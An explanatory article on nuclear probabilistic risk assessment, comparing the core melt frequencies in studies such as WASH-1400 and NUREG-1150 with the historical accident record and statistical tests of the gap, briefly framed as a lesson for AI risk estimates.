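# Observed nuclear core melts, probabilistic risk assessment, and the lesson drawn for AI risk estimates

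## How reactor accident probabilities are calculated and what was predicted

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an engineering method for estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, estimate the frequency of each, and add the frequencies up. The nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1970s because severe reactor accidents were too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, several researchers compared PRA results with the accident record and found more accidents than the calculations implied, though the size of the gap depends on what they count and which calculation they use. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this comparison as a reason to expect that formal models of AI risk will also underestimate the likelihood of rare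 disasters.

### How a core melts

A typical power reactor holds about 100 tons of uranium, in thin metal rods, inside a steel vessel full of water. Splitting uranium atoms heats the water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction almost at once, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep producing heat. This decay heat starts at a few percent of the operating level and falls slowly. If every cooling system fails, the water boils off and the uncovered fuel heats towards its melting point, about 5,000 °F (2,800 °C). This account follows the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States.

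Core damage means serious overheating of the fuel, and a core melt is core damage in which some or all of the fuel melts. In the Three Mile Island accident, core melt followed core damage by about 40 minutes, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), in which NRC staff answer critics of PRA. In many PRAs, analysts don't distinguish between the two because they assume that an accident bad enough to damage the core will probably melt it before anyone can intervene.

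Neither event necessarily harms anyone outside the plant. Most reactors stand inside a nearly leaktight containment building, where sprays, pools and filters trap radioactive particles and many more settle on the walls. WASH-1400 predicted that a fully molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor, leaving most of its radioactivity in the soil. Far more radioactivity escapes if pressure bursts the building early. A major release therefore requires both the core and the containment to fail, and its frequency is the frequency of core melts multiplied by the probability that containment fails once a core has melted.

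The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), reflects the difference. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Containment held, and the accident is rated level 5. In April 1986, a power surge during a test at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, blew apart a reactor that had no Western-style containment building. That accident is rated level 7. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, a tsunami then flooded its backup power equipment, and three cores melted over the following days. This accident is also rated level 7.

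Siu and colleagues list estimated releases of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid. The estimates are 0.55 terabecquerels (trillion decays per second) for Three Mile Island, 130,000 for Fukushima and 1.2 million for Chernobyl. All three accidents count as core melts, but only Fukushima and Chernobyl count as major releases.

### From a broken pipe to a frequency

A PRA starts with initiating events, such as a cooling pipe breaking or the plant losing power from the grid. Analysts estimate how often each event will happen, then work out what could follow, as the NRC explains in its public introduction to the method. They draw an event tree, which forks at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence, and some paths end in core damage.

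Analysts need a probability for each fork, but whole safety systems fail too rarely to provide good statistics. They therefore build a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it. Individual components fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Multiplying along a path gives the frequency of that sequence, and the NRC's analysts add up all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). This calculation is a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 extends it to releases from the plant, and Level 3 to the effects on people outside the plant.

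A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose an initiating event happens once in a hundred years at a given reactor, and two backup systems stand ready, each of which fails once in 100 demands. The core suffers damage only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the frequency is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million per year. Now add a common cause, a flood perhaps, or the same wiring mistake in both systems, that disables the two backups together once in 1,000 demands. The chance of losing both becomes 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001), or about 0.0011, and the frequency becomes

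0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011,

about 1 in 90,000 per year. A fault ten times rarer than the failure of either backup has multiplied the answer by eleven. Better hardware barely helps, either. If engineers make each backup ten times more reliable and leave the common cause alone, the result moves only to about 1 in 100,000. And if the analysts never thought of the common cause, they will report 1 in a million, with nothing in the calculation to warn them.

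Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event that disables several safeguards which the model treats as independent. The tsunami at Fukushima was one.

Analysts use expert judgment for quantities on which there are hardly any data, such as the behaviour of molten fuel on concrete. The most elaborate use of expert judgment was in the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), a 1990 study of five American plants. The project staff assembled seven panels of three to ten experts. Trainers warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then prepared their own analyses over one to four months, discussed their methods as a group, and gave their probabilities in private so that nobody would drift towards the majority. The staff weighted all the experts equally. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the resulting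 distributions to produce a spread of core damage frequencies for each plant. The staff acknowledged that this spread is itself subjective.

The spread complicates comparison with history, which requires a single number. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 (the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The median is 1 in 100,000, but the high values pull the mean up to 2.7 in 100,000. The expected number of accidents should be calculated from the mean, so a critic who uses medians will exaggerate the gap between predicted and observed accidents.

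Even a wide published range may leave out the most important source of uncertainty. The ranges mostly cover uncertain inputs, such as the failure rate of a valve. They seldom cover doubts about the model itself, and analysts typically put no number on completeness uncertainty, which comes from accident sequences missing from the model.

### WASH-1400 and its reception

Before WASH-1400, estimates of reactor accident probabilities came from expert opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a catastrophic accident that involved the loss of both cooling and containment at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

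Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the new study, which took three years and about 60 people and cost some four million dollars. The NRC team concluded that American light-water reactors, the water-cooled type in commercial use there, would have about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The operating record was too short to test this estimate. The United States had some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melt, and the chance of such a record would have been better than one in three even if the melt rate were a hundred times higher than estimated.

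Rasmussen's team looked at earthquakes and floods, but Siu and colleagues point out that it did not quantify how much earthquakes, or fires and floods inside the plant, added to the core damage frequency. The team conceded that it could not prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

The executive summary caused most of the trouble. In it, the team compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites, and put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. The team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by about a factor of five. The NRC acknowledges in a later history of the episode that this confident presentation hid how uncertain the calculations were. Critics attacked the calculations, Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC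 about his misgivings, and in 1977 the agency appointed an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but they believed the report had greatly understated the error bounds. They attributed this to a lack of data, the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures, and questionable statistics. They also judged that, with adequate data, event trees and fault trees were the best available tools for estimating accident probabilities.

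The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979, in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. The withdrawal was partial, but The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, televised in the following days, reported that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the report. In answer to a letter of 23 January, the NRC insisted that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 but had accepted the Lewis report.

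The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks after the statement. Both major inquiries into the accident nevertheless urged the NRC to use PRA more, and some of its defenders have since claimed that WASH-1400 predicted the accident.

### Later estimates

NUREG-1150 covered three pressurized-water reactors (Surry, Sequoyah and Zion) and two boiling-water reactors (Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf). The NRC staff's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the study that compares the plants, reported substantially lower core damage frequencies for the boiling-water reactors from accidents that begin inside the plant. Grand Gulf's median was near 1 in a million per reactor-year. The staff advised caution with any estimate below 1 in 100,000, because events outside the scope of the study could make the true frequency higher. They also estimated how often containment would fail after core damage, which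 affects the chance of a major release.

WASH-1400 had also examined Surry and Peach Bottom, and the medians for both plants had since fallen, partly because of plant improvements and partly because of better modelling. But the analysts had also found failures that Rasmussen's team had missed, including leaking seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water. Including the seals raised the estimated frequency of small coolant leaks at Surry tenfold, though new cross-connections between the plant's two reactors more than offset this increase.

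The PRAs that American plant owners completed in the mid-1990s imply an average of roughly 1 core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues later reviewed newer estimates for 61 American reactors. These estimates were mostly from 2008 or later and covered fires, floods and earthquakes as well as internal failures. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a mean of about 1 in 20,000. The mean matches the WASH-1400 figure largely by coincidence, since WASH-1400 left out hazards that the newer estimates include. Estimates for new reactor designs are lower, between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25 million.

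### Targets

Regulators set targets for how rare accidents should be, and these are easily mistaken for forecasts because the numbers look alike. The best-known American target is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, a memorandum to the NRC's staff, Chilk (1990) reported that the commissioners considered this a useful benchmark for judging regulations on accident prevention. They did not make it a licensing requirement, because they thought PRA results were still too uncertain for that. In a 1997 paper, the NRC's staff stressed that the commissioners had meant the safety goals for general rules, not for decisions about particular plants.

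The 1 in 10,000 benchmark partly reflects what the committee that proposed it thought a PRA could prove. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the figure in 1980 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records that the committee doubted anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and other multiple failures, and therefore wanted a separate limit on releases.

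Two other numbers from the 1990 memorandum often appear alongside it. One is a proposed guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release. The other is 1 in 100,000 for core damage, which was the industry's own goal for future designs. The commissioners praised that goal but declined to make it a requirement.

### What PRA is for today

NRC staff keep a PRA model of every commercial reactor operating in the United States. They use PRA to plan inspections, rank the faults that inspectors find, and judge owners' requests to change a plant's licence conditions. PRA findings also contributed to a 1988 rule requiring plants to withstand a total loss of alternating current for a set period. In each case the results are one input among several. Much of this work involves estimating how far a proposed change would raise or lower the core damage frequency. An error common to the calculations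 before and after the change largely cancels, so a PRA can rank two options correctly even when the total frequency it estimates is badly off.

The accident record tests the total, because a PRA's probabilities imply an expected number of accidents for any stretch of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues object that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation of the odds for two fair dice, which shows that seven is the most likely sum without predicting the next roll. That is true of a single roll, but the odds also imply how often each sum should appear over many rolls, and a gambler who keeps seeing twelves has reason to doubt the dice. They also add up the plant estimates to get a yearly chance of about 1 in 200 of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States, or 1 in 20 over a decade if nothing changes.

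## Counting past accidents: the two studies and what they found

Testing a PRA's total against history requires a count of accidents and a count of reactor-years. Researchers broadly agree on the reactor-years, but their accident counts range from two to eleven, depending on whether they count releases or melts, whether they count sites or reactors, and whether they include early prototypes or only standard commercial plants. The two best-known counts come from atmospheric scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany and from two researchers linked to CIRED, a French environmental research centre.

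### A fallout model with an accident rate inside

Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, mainly wanted to know where radioactivity would land after a major accident at any of the world's 440 reactors. They used a global atmospheric model with 2005 weather to simulate releases of caesium-137 and iodine-131 from every reactor, scaling Chernobyl's release to each reactor's capacity. On average, only about 8% of the caesium landed within 50 km, and about half travelled more than 1,000 km.

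To turn these deposits into risks, they needed the yearly probability of a major accident. For each place on the map, they divided the modelled caesium deposit by 40 kilobecquerels per square metre, their threshold for contamination, and multiplied the result by that probability. Doubling the probability therefore doubles the calculated risk everywhere on the map.

They took the rate from the historical record. Counting only INES level 7 accidents, they found four melted reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Civilian reactors ran for about 14,500 reactor-years from 1954, when the Soviet plant at Obninsk opened, to 2011, which gives a rate of 1 in 3,625 per reactor-year. They lowered this to 1 in 5,000 because a count made so soon after an accident is biased upwards. The correction goes in the right direction, but 1 in 5,000 is just a convenient round number.

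They wrote that the rounded rate implies a major accident somewhere "about once every few decades", depending on how one counts Fukushima. With 440 reactors, that rate means one reactor melts every 11 years, so "every few decades" is right only if a major accident usually melts several reactors.

Three Mile Island is missing from the count because it was a level 5 accident. Lelieveld, Lawrence and Kunkel (2013) called the omission conservative in a question-and-answer follow-up, *Comment on "Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents"*, because it lowers the estimate. The omission makes sense for a study of fallout, but it means they counted only accidents in which a lot of radioactivity escaped, so the count can't show how often containment works.

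### Twice or two hundred times the prediction

Lelieveld and colleagues compared their rate with a prediction based on five probabilities, which they attribute to an appendix of NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants. The probabilities are a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a core melt, a 1 in 100 chance that containment then fails, and a 1 in 10 chance each of an unfavourable wind, a temperature inversion (a layer of warm air that traps pollution near the ground) and a failed evacuation. Their product is 1 in a billion per reactor-year.

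The team dropped the last three factors. Their model handled the weather directly, and an accident ruins the land whether or not people get away in time. That left two possible predictions:

core melt: 1 in 10,000

core melt and containment failure: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

The rate of 1 in 5,000 is twice the first and 200 times the second. (The 2012 paper also gives a factor of 275, which comes from the unrounded 1 in 3,625.)

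The factor of two comes from comparing a count of major releases with a prediction for all core melts, including contained ones. The factor of 200 is the right comparison because it sets the releases the team counted against predicted releases, but it depends entirely on the 1 in 100 figure.

That number looks more like an illustration than a finding. All five factors are round powers of ten, and the chain, as Lelieveld and colleagues reproduce it, names no plant, whereas the NRC reported a core damage frequency for each of the five plants. As a general finding, the number would also fit poorly with the WASH-1400 team's conclusion that a large core melt at Peach Bottom could severely challenge the containment. The drafts of NUREG-1150 supported that conclusion.

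*The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) describes a much higher figure from ExternE, a 1995 European study of the side effects of energy production. ExternE's analysts assumed 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and a 2 in 10 chance that some of the radioactivity would escape. That gives 1 release in 100,000 reactor-years, and the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is only 20 times higher. The melt frequency came from early studies by the French utility EDF, which left out earthquakes and floods. EDF's later figure was ten times lower. With the same chance of escape, the observed release rate would again be 200 times higher than the estimate.

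The accident record is thin, but it counts against the 1 in 100 figure. Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building, so it can't be used to test the figure. Containment held at Three Mile Island and failed at three Fukushima reactors. Even if Fukushima counts as a single failure, a 1 in 100 chance of failure per accident would give only a 2% chance of at least one failure in two accidents.

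The factors also depend on which core melt frequency is used. In 2013 Lelieveld and colleagues quoted the NRC as putting most of the plants it had analysed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but the chain contains only the higher frequency. Starting from the lower one would turn the factors of 2 and 200 into 20 and 2,000. Lelieveld's team said that ideally they would have used the PRA for each reactor in the world, but that these were not available to them. They therefore tested one generic American figure applied to every reactor on Earth, including Soviet designs that the American analysts had not considered.

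### The referees' objections

*Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* posts reviews online beside the draft, including two of "Global risk of radioactive fallout after nuclear reactor accidents". Anonymous Referee #1 (2011) called the paper "spectacular" and wrote that it made living on the American East Coast less appealing. Anonymous Referee #2 (2011) thought the work was rushed and objected that the NRC's probabilities are not independent, so one cannot simply multiply them, and that the NRC's analysis was far more detailed than the five numbers suggest. In the published paper, the team agreed that the factors are not independent and added that the true risk should therefore be higher than 1 in a billion.

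The most detailed criticism came from Seibert, Arnold and colleagues (2012), members of flexRISK, a project that models nuclear risk in Europe. They wrote that two or four cases cannot give a reliable frequency for large releases, but that they may be a reason to question the frequencies in PRAs. These statements are compatible because a handful of accidents gives only a rough rate, but a rough rate can be enough to reject a prediction that is a hundred times too low. They also objected to giving every reactor the same probability, and to the draft's failure to separate core melts from large releases.

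Their main objection to the fallout maps was that a real accident lasts hours or days and heavily contaminates a few areas, while a release spread over a year contaminates many areas lightly. A city could therefore stay below the threshold on the map and still be at risk of severe contamination. The editor, Dubey (2012), urged the team to strengthen the paper significantly. The team responded by simulating the same caesium release at Chernobyl and Fukushima in each of 52 separate weeks, and found that the average deposits closely matched those from the year-long release. This match was nearly inevitable because deposits in their model are roughly proportional to emissions, and it doesn't show how often a single accident would push a given city over the threshold.

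The treatment of Fukushima matters more for the accident count. In 2013 Lelieveld and colleagues defended counting it as three independent accidents. They argued that the safety provisions of different reactors must be independent, and that a tsunami or terrorist attack could just as well hit reactors far apart, even in different countries. They added that it would be wrong to treat the plant as a single unit, because some of its reactors didn't melt. They accepted that they could have counted plants instead, with Fukushima as a fraction of a plant.

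This is a weak defence of independence. Safety provisions are required to be independent, but at Fukushima one tsunami defeated the provisions of three reactors. The reactors that escaped core melt offer little support for independence either, since they were already shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck.

A better argument for counting three is that a core damage frequency is an average per reactor, and three reactors melted. Their shared cause doesn't bias that average, but it makes it much less certain, because three melts from one wave provide little more information than one. One should therefore count reactors to estimate the rate, though it's safer to count separate accidents when judging how far to trust it.

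### Ha-Duong and Journé's accident list

There is no authoritative, comprehensive and public record of nuclear power plant accidents, so Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, compiled their own from peer-reviewed papers and other literature. They posted their accident list and code with the article.

They report that the historical frequency of at least one level 7 accident somewhere in the world in a randomly chosen five-year period is 14%. For at least one accident at level 4 or above, it is 67%. If accidents occur at a steady rate, these figures correspond to one level 7 accident about every 33 years and one accident at level 4 or above every four or five years. The level 7 rate roughly matches two accidents since the 1940s, which suggests that they counted Fukushima once. Counting its three melted reactors separately would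 have made four accidents and given a frequency of about 26%.

They warn that the results are uncertain because the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy. Lelieveld and colleagues' table of accidents at INES levels 4 to 7, compiled partly from Wikipedia, shows the difficulty. Of its 20 entries, 18 date from 1986 or earlier, before INES existed, so their ratings were assigned retrospectively. Four entries have split ratings such as "4–5". Most have no release figure for either iodine or caesium.

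Neither percentage is a test of PRA, and the study's abstract doesn't mention the method. The percentages are also hard to compare with PRA results, because they describe calendar years for the whole world, not reactor-years. The level 4 figure has no obvious counterpart in a PRA, since a level 4 accident need not involve a core melt.

Summaries of this literature tend to blur the difference. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette as writing that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that PRA "dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents". Their *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) lists Ha-Duong and Journé in its references, so a reader could easily mistake Ha-Duong and Journé's study for one of those tests of PRA. It is safer to cite that study for how often accidents have happened.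 Lelieveld and colleagues did make a comparison, but they used the generic 1990 figures rather than the PRAs of the plants that melted.

### How much the choice of count matters

The three best-known accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting each once gives three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 4,800 reactor-years.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of accidents is then 14,500/10,000 = 1.45. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* accidents, when the expected number is *m*, is

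e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With *m* = 1.45, the probabilities of zero, one and two accidents are 23%, 34% and 25%, which leaves about an 18% chance of three or more. The record is somewhat worse than expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but not surprisingly so. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 0.05%. At 1 in 20,000, the mean of the newer American estimates, it would be about 4%.

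The same distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of roughly 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700. Kaiser (2012), in *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants after Fukushima*, reached almost the same result for accidents at level 5 or above: 21 per 100,000 reactor-years, with an interval from 4 to 62. Kaiser judged this compatible with a PRA for a typical German reactor, which makes the study an exception to "almost universally", although an interval that wide is compatible with many predictions.

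The picture changes with the count. The table uses 14,500 reactor-years throughout.

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three best-known accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 18% |
| Reactors that melted in them | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 8,900 to 1 in 1,200 | 1.6% |
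| Longer list of core melts, Fukushima once | 9 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 850 | 0.002% |
| Longer list, every reactor | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 740 | 0.00004% |

The rows with five and eleven reactors are calculated as if the Fukushima melts were independent, so their intervals are too narrow and their percentages too low. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, gave a range of 3 to 5 core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years instead of a single count. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years would predict about one.

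The count of eleven consists of Fukushima's three melts and eight earlier ones that Lévêque takes from a list by the American physicist Thomas Cochran. The eight occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Saint-Laurent in France (two melts), Chapelcross in Scotland, Greifswald in East Germany, and two American sodium-cooled reactors, Fermi 1 and an experimental unit near Los Angeles. A book chapter, *General Conclusions*, divides eleven by 14,400 reactor-years and reports a rate 10 to 100 times higher than PRA estimates.

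This is the largest gap, and it depends on the older accidents rather than on Fukushima, since nine accidents are almost as hard to reconcile with 1 in 10,000 as eleven melted reactors are. Some of the older accidents were small partial melts, and several happened in experimental or gas-cooled reactors, which the American PRAs of water-cooled plants were not meant to describe. The industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, separates accidents in experimental and military reactors from the commercial record. Sources also disagree about how severe the older accidents were. Lévêque writes that core melts rank at level 5 or higher, but the table by Lelieveld and colleagues puts Fermi 1 and the 1980 Saint-Laurent accident at level 4 and leaves out three of Lévêque's eight.

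Lelieveld and colleagues cite a higher total of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s. Counting the military melts would overstate the rate unless military reactor-years were also added to the 14,500.

Two accidents caused major releases. If the rate were 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 1 in 10,000. At ExternE's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 1%. Both predicted rates look too low, even with Fukushima counted as one accident.

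All these totals stop in 2011, just after an accident, when the observed rate is highest. About 430 reactors have operated worldwide in a typical year since then, so the total is now probably near 21,000 reactor-years, though this is an estimate from the size of the fleet and not an official count by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No further core melt has occurred. Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents rises from 18% to 35% with the longer record. The chance of five or more melted reactors rises from 1.6% to 6%, and the chance of eleven or more is still about 1 in 77,000.

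## Statistical tests of the gap and explanations for it

Whether the accident record contradicts PRA depends on which PRA result is tested. The strongest rejection is of some of the lowest estimates, published by the builders and operators of new reactor designs, which are far below the 1 in 10,000 of the American studies.

### Testing the lowest estimates

In 2006, officials of the Nuclear Power Corporation of India gave a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju tested this figure against the accident record in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (preprint 2014, journal article 2016), along with the manufacturers' figures for the French EPR (about 1 in 1.4 million) and the American AP1000 (about 1 in 2 million).

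Raju counted eight core damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or six if Fukushima counts once. Raju used a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability distribution over possible accident rates, called a prior, and updates it with the observed accidents. The prior was flat, meaning that it treated every rate as equally likely. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the updated probability that the true rate is below *r* equals the chance that a Poisson variable with mean *r* × *T* is at least *n* + 1. For a rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the mean is about 0.0015. With six accidents, the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10 million is therefore the chance of seven or more, which is 4 in a trillion trillion.

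Raju gives no number for 1 in 10,000, but the same formula yields 0.1% for six accidents and 0.003% for eight. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, it yields 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for rejection.

A flat prior isn't neutral either. If the highest rate under consideration is 1 in 100, a flat prior assigns 90% probability to rates above 1 in 1,000 and only 1% to rates below 1 in 10,000. A prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten would raise the 7% to about 20%, but would make no practical difference to the conclusion about 1 in 10 million.

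New reactors may be safer than old ones, so Raju also let the accident rate fall as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50. The probability for Kudankulam rose only to 2 in 100 million billion. But this result depends heavily on the limit of 50. Reactors would have to become about 4,000 times safer to get from the historical rate of about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10 million, and the model almost rules that out from the start. Evidence for such an improvement would have to come from somewhere other than the accident record, since these designs had hardly any operating history.

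### Learning, and the effect of Fukushima

In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), Rose and Sweeting looked directly for improvement. They counted four core melts in power reactors (Chapelcross, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 14,766 reactor-years. Their 2016 companion article gives the rate as 1 in 3,704 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, which includes 1 in 10,000.

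Four melts are too few to show a trend, so the analysis also used longer lists that include lesser events. A list from *The Guardian* contains 16 events of INES level 2 or above at power reactors, with a steady rate of about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. In a larger list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. This is slow learning, because the industry's accumulated experience grew about 150-fold over the same period.

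The *Guardian* result is weaker than it sounds because there are so few events that the margin of error on the trend includes a sixfold improvement. Sovacool's list has a different problem. It contains 54 American events, while the rate in other countries would imply about 15. Rose and Sweeting couldn't tell whether American plants have more accidents or newspapers report American accidents more often.

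Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) asked in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* how much one accident should change the estimated probability. They fitted four models to ten core melts, including Fukushima.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a PRA estimate as the prior | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
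| Steady trend over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years weigh more | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times as high |

The choice of model affects the result far more than Fukushima does. If the model includes a trend over time, the record agrees with the PRAs even with Fukushima included. However, the two earliest melts happened at small experimental reactors in California and Idaho, so part of the trend comes from the move from prototypes to commercial plants.

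Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the last model because the data failed a test of independence between years. Its results are hard to accept, because a rate of 1 in 510 per reactor-year across 433 reactors means nearly one core melt a year, and none has followed. The working paper also reports a tenfold increase in its abstract but a 44-fold increase in its results. The abstract of the 2014 journal version states only that this model gives a greater increase than the others.

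### The size of losses

A PRA could get the frequency of accidents right and still understate how bad the worst ones are. The severity of the worst accidents depends on the tail of the distribution of losses. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values become rare so quickly that the largest is never far from the rest. Extreme values become rare more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, where a single value can exceed the sum of all the others.

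Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared a PRA loss curve with 99 events from Sovacool's database, each of which killed someone or cost at least $50,000. The PRA curve comes from WASH-1400 and falls steeply beyond $1 billion. The recorded losses follow a power law instead:

probability of a loss of at least *S* = *C* / *S*^0.7

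Under this law, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Events that cost more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the PRA curve implies. Because the exponent is below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so in practice the next disaster can always sharply raise the average of past losses.

A simple model illustrates how such a gap could arise. An accident passes through a series of stages, with a fixed chance of reaching the next one and a fixed multiplication of the damage each time. A 90% chance of continuing and a damage factor of 1.05 fit the PRA curve, while 95% and 1.10 fit the actual losses. The chance of getting through 50 stages is 0.5% in the first case and 7.7% in the second. The model doesn't prove that accidents work this way, but it shows that small errors in the probability of escalation can produce large errors in the estimated probability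 of extreme losses.

The hundredfold gap is the most direct evidence that PRA understates tails, but the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. Sovacool's events come from many kinds of nuclear facility and include damage to the plant and lost production, whereas PRAs that estimate consequences mainly cover harm outside the plant. The PRA curve dates from the 1970s, although Sornette and colleagues say later studies broadly confirmed it. They also caution that Sovacool's database isn't reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

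In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) expanded the database to 216 events. Events costing at least $20 million became much less frequent after the 1960s, and their rate levelled off in the late 1980s at about 0.003 per reactor per year. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total cost. In the earlier version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the median cost of events above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became fatter, with an exponent of about 0.55.

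The authors suspect that reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small events would also have lowered the median. The study of 99 events found no significant change in the tail over time, and the fat tail appears in both datasets.

They also argue that the largest accidents are "dragon-kings", events too big to belong to the same distribution as the rest. This claim is shakier, because the statistical test for radioactive releases uses only 15 events. Four of those are the supposed dragon-kings, and one of the four is Three Mile Island, which released very little iodine.

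### The pooling objection

All these tests combine very different reactors. A PRA describes one plant at one time, with its own site, equipment and procedures. The accident record includes gas-cooled reactors of the 1960s, a Soviet reactor without Western-style containment, and a Japanese plant on a coast exposed to tsunamis. None of their accidents shows that the PRA of a plant in Virginia was wrong.

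The plants also changed. After Three Mile Island, the industry introduced full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and plant-specific PRAs to find and remove weaknesses. If these measures worked, one would expect a bad early record and low estimates today, and both could be accurate. PRA specialists add that many PRAs cover only normal operation or only failures that begin inside the plant, so their results are not comparable with a record of accidents from every cause.

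American light-water reactors, which have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, offer a cleaner test. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives a total of about 4,300 reactor-years for the United States. A little under 100 reactors have been running since then, which brings the total for light-water reactors to roughly 5,100. If the true rate were one melt per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be 40%. It would be 22% at 1 in 20,000, the mean of the newer American estimates, and 5% at 1 in 100,000. The American record therefore gives no reason to reject the American PRAs.

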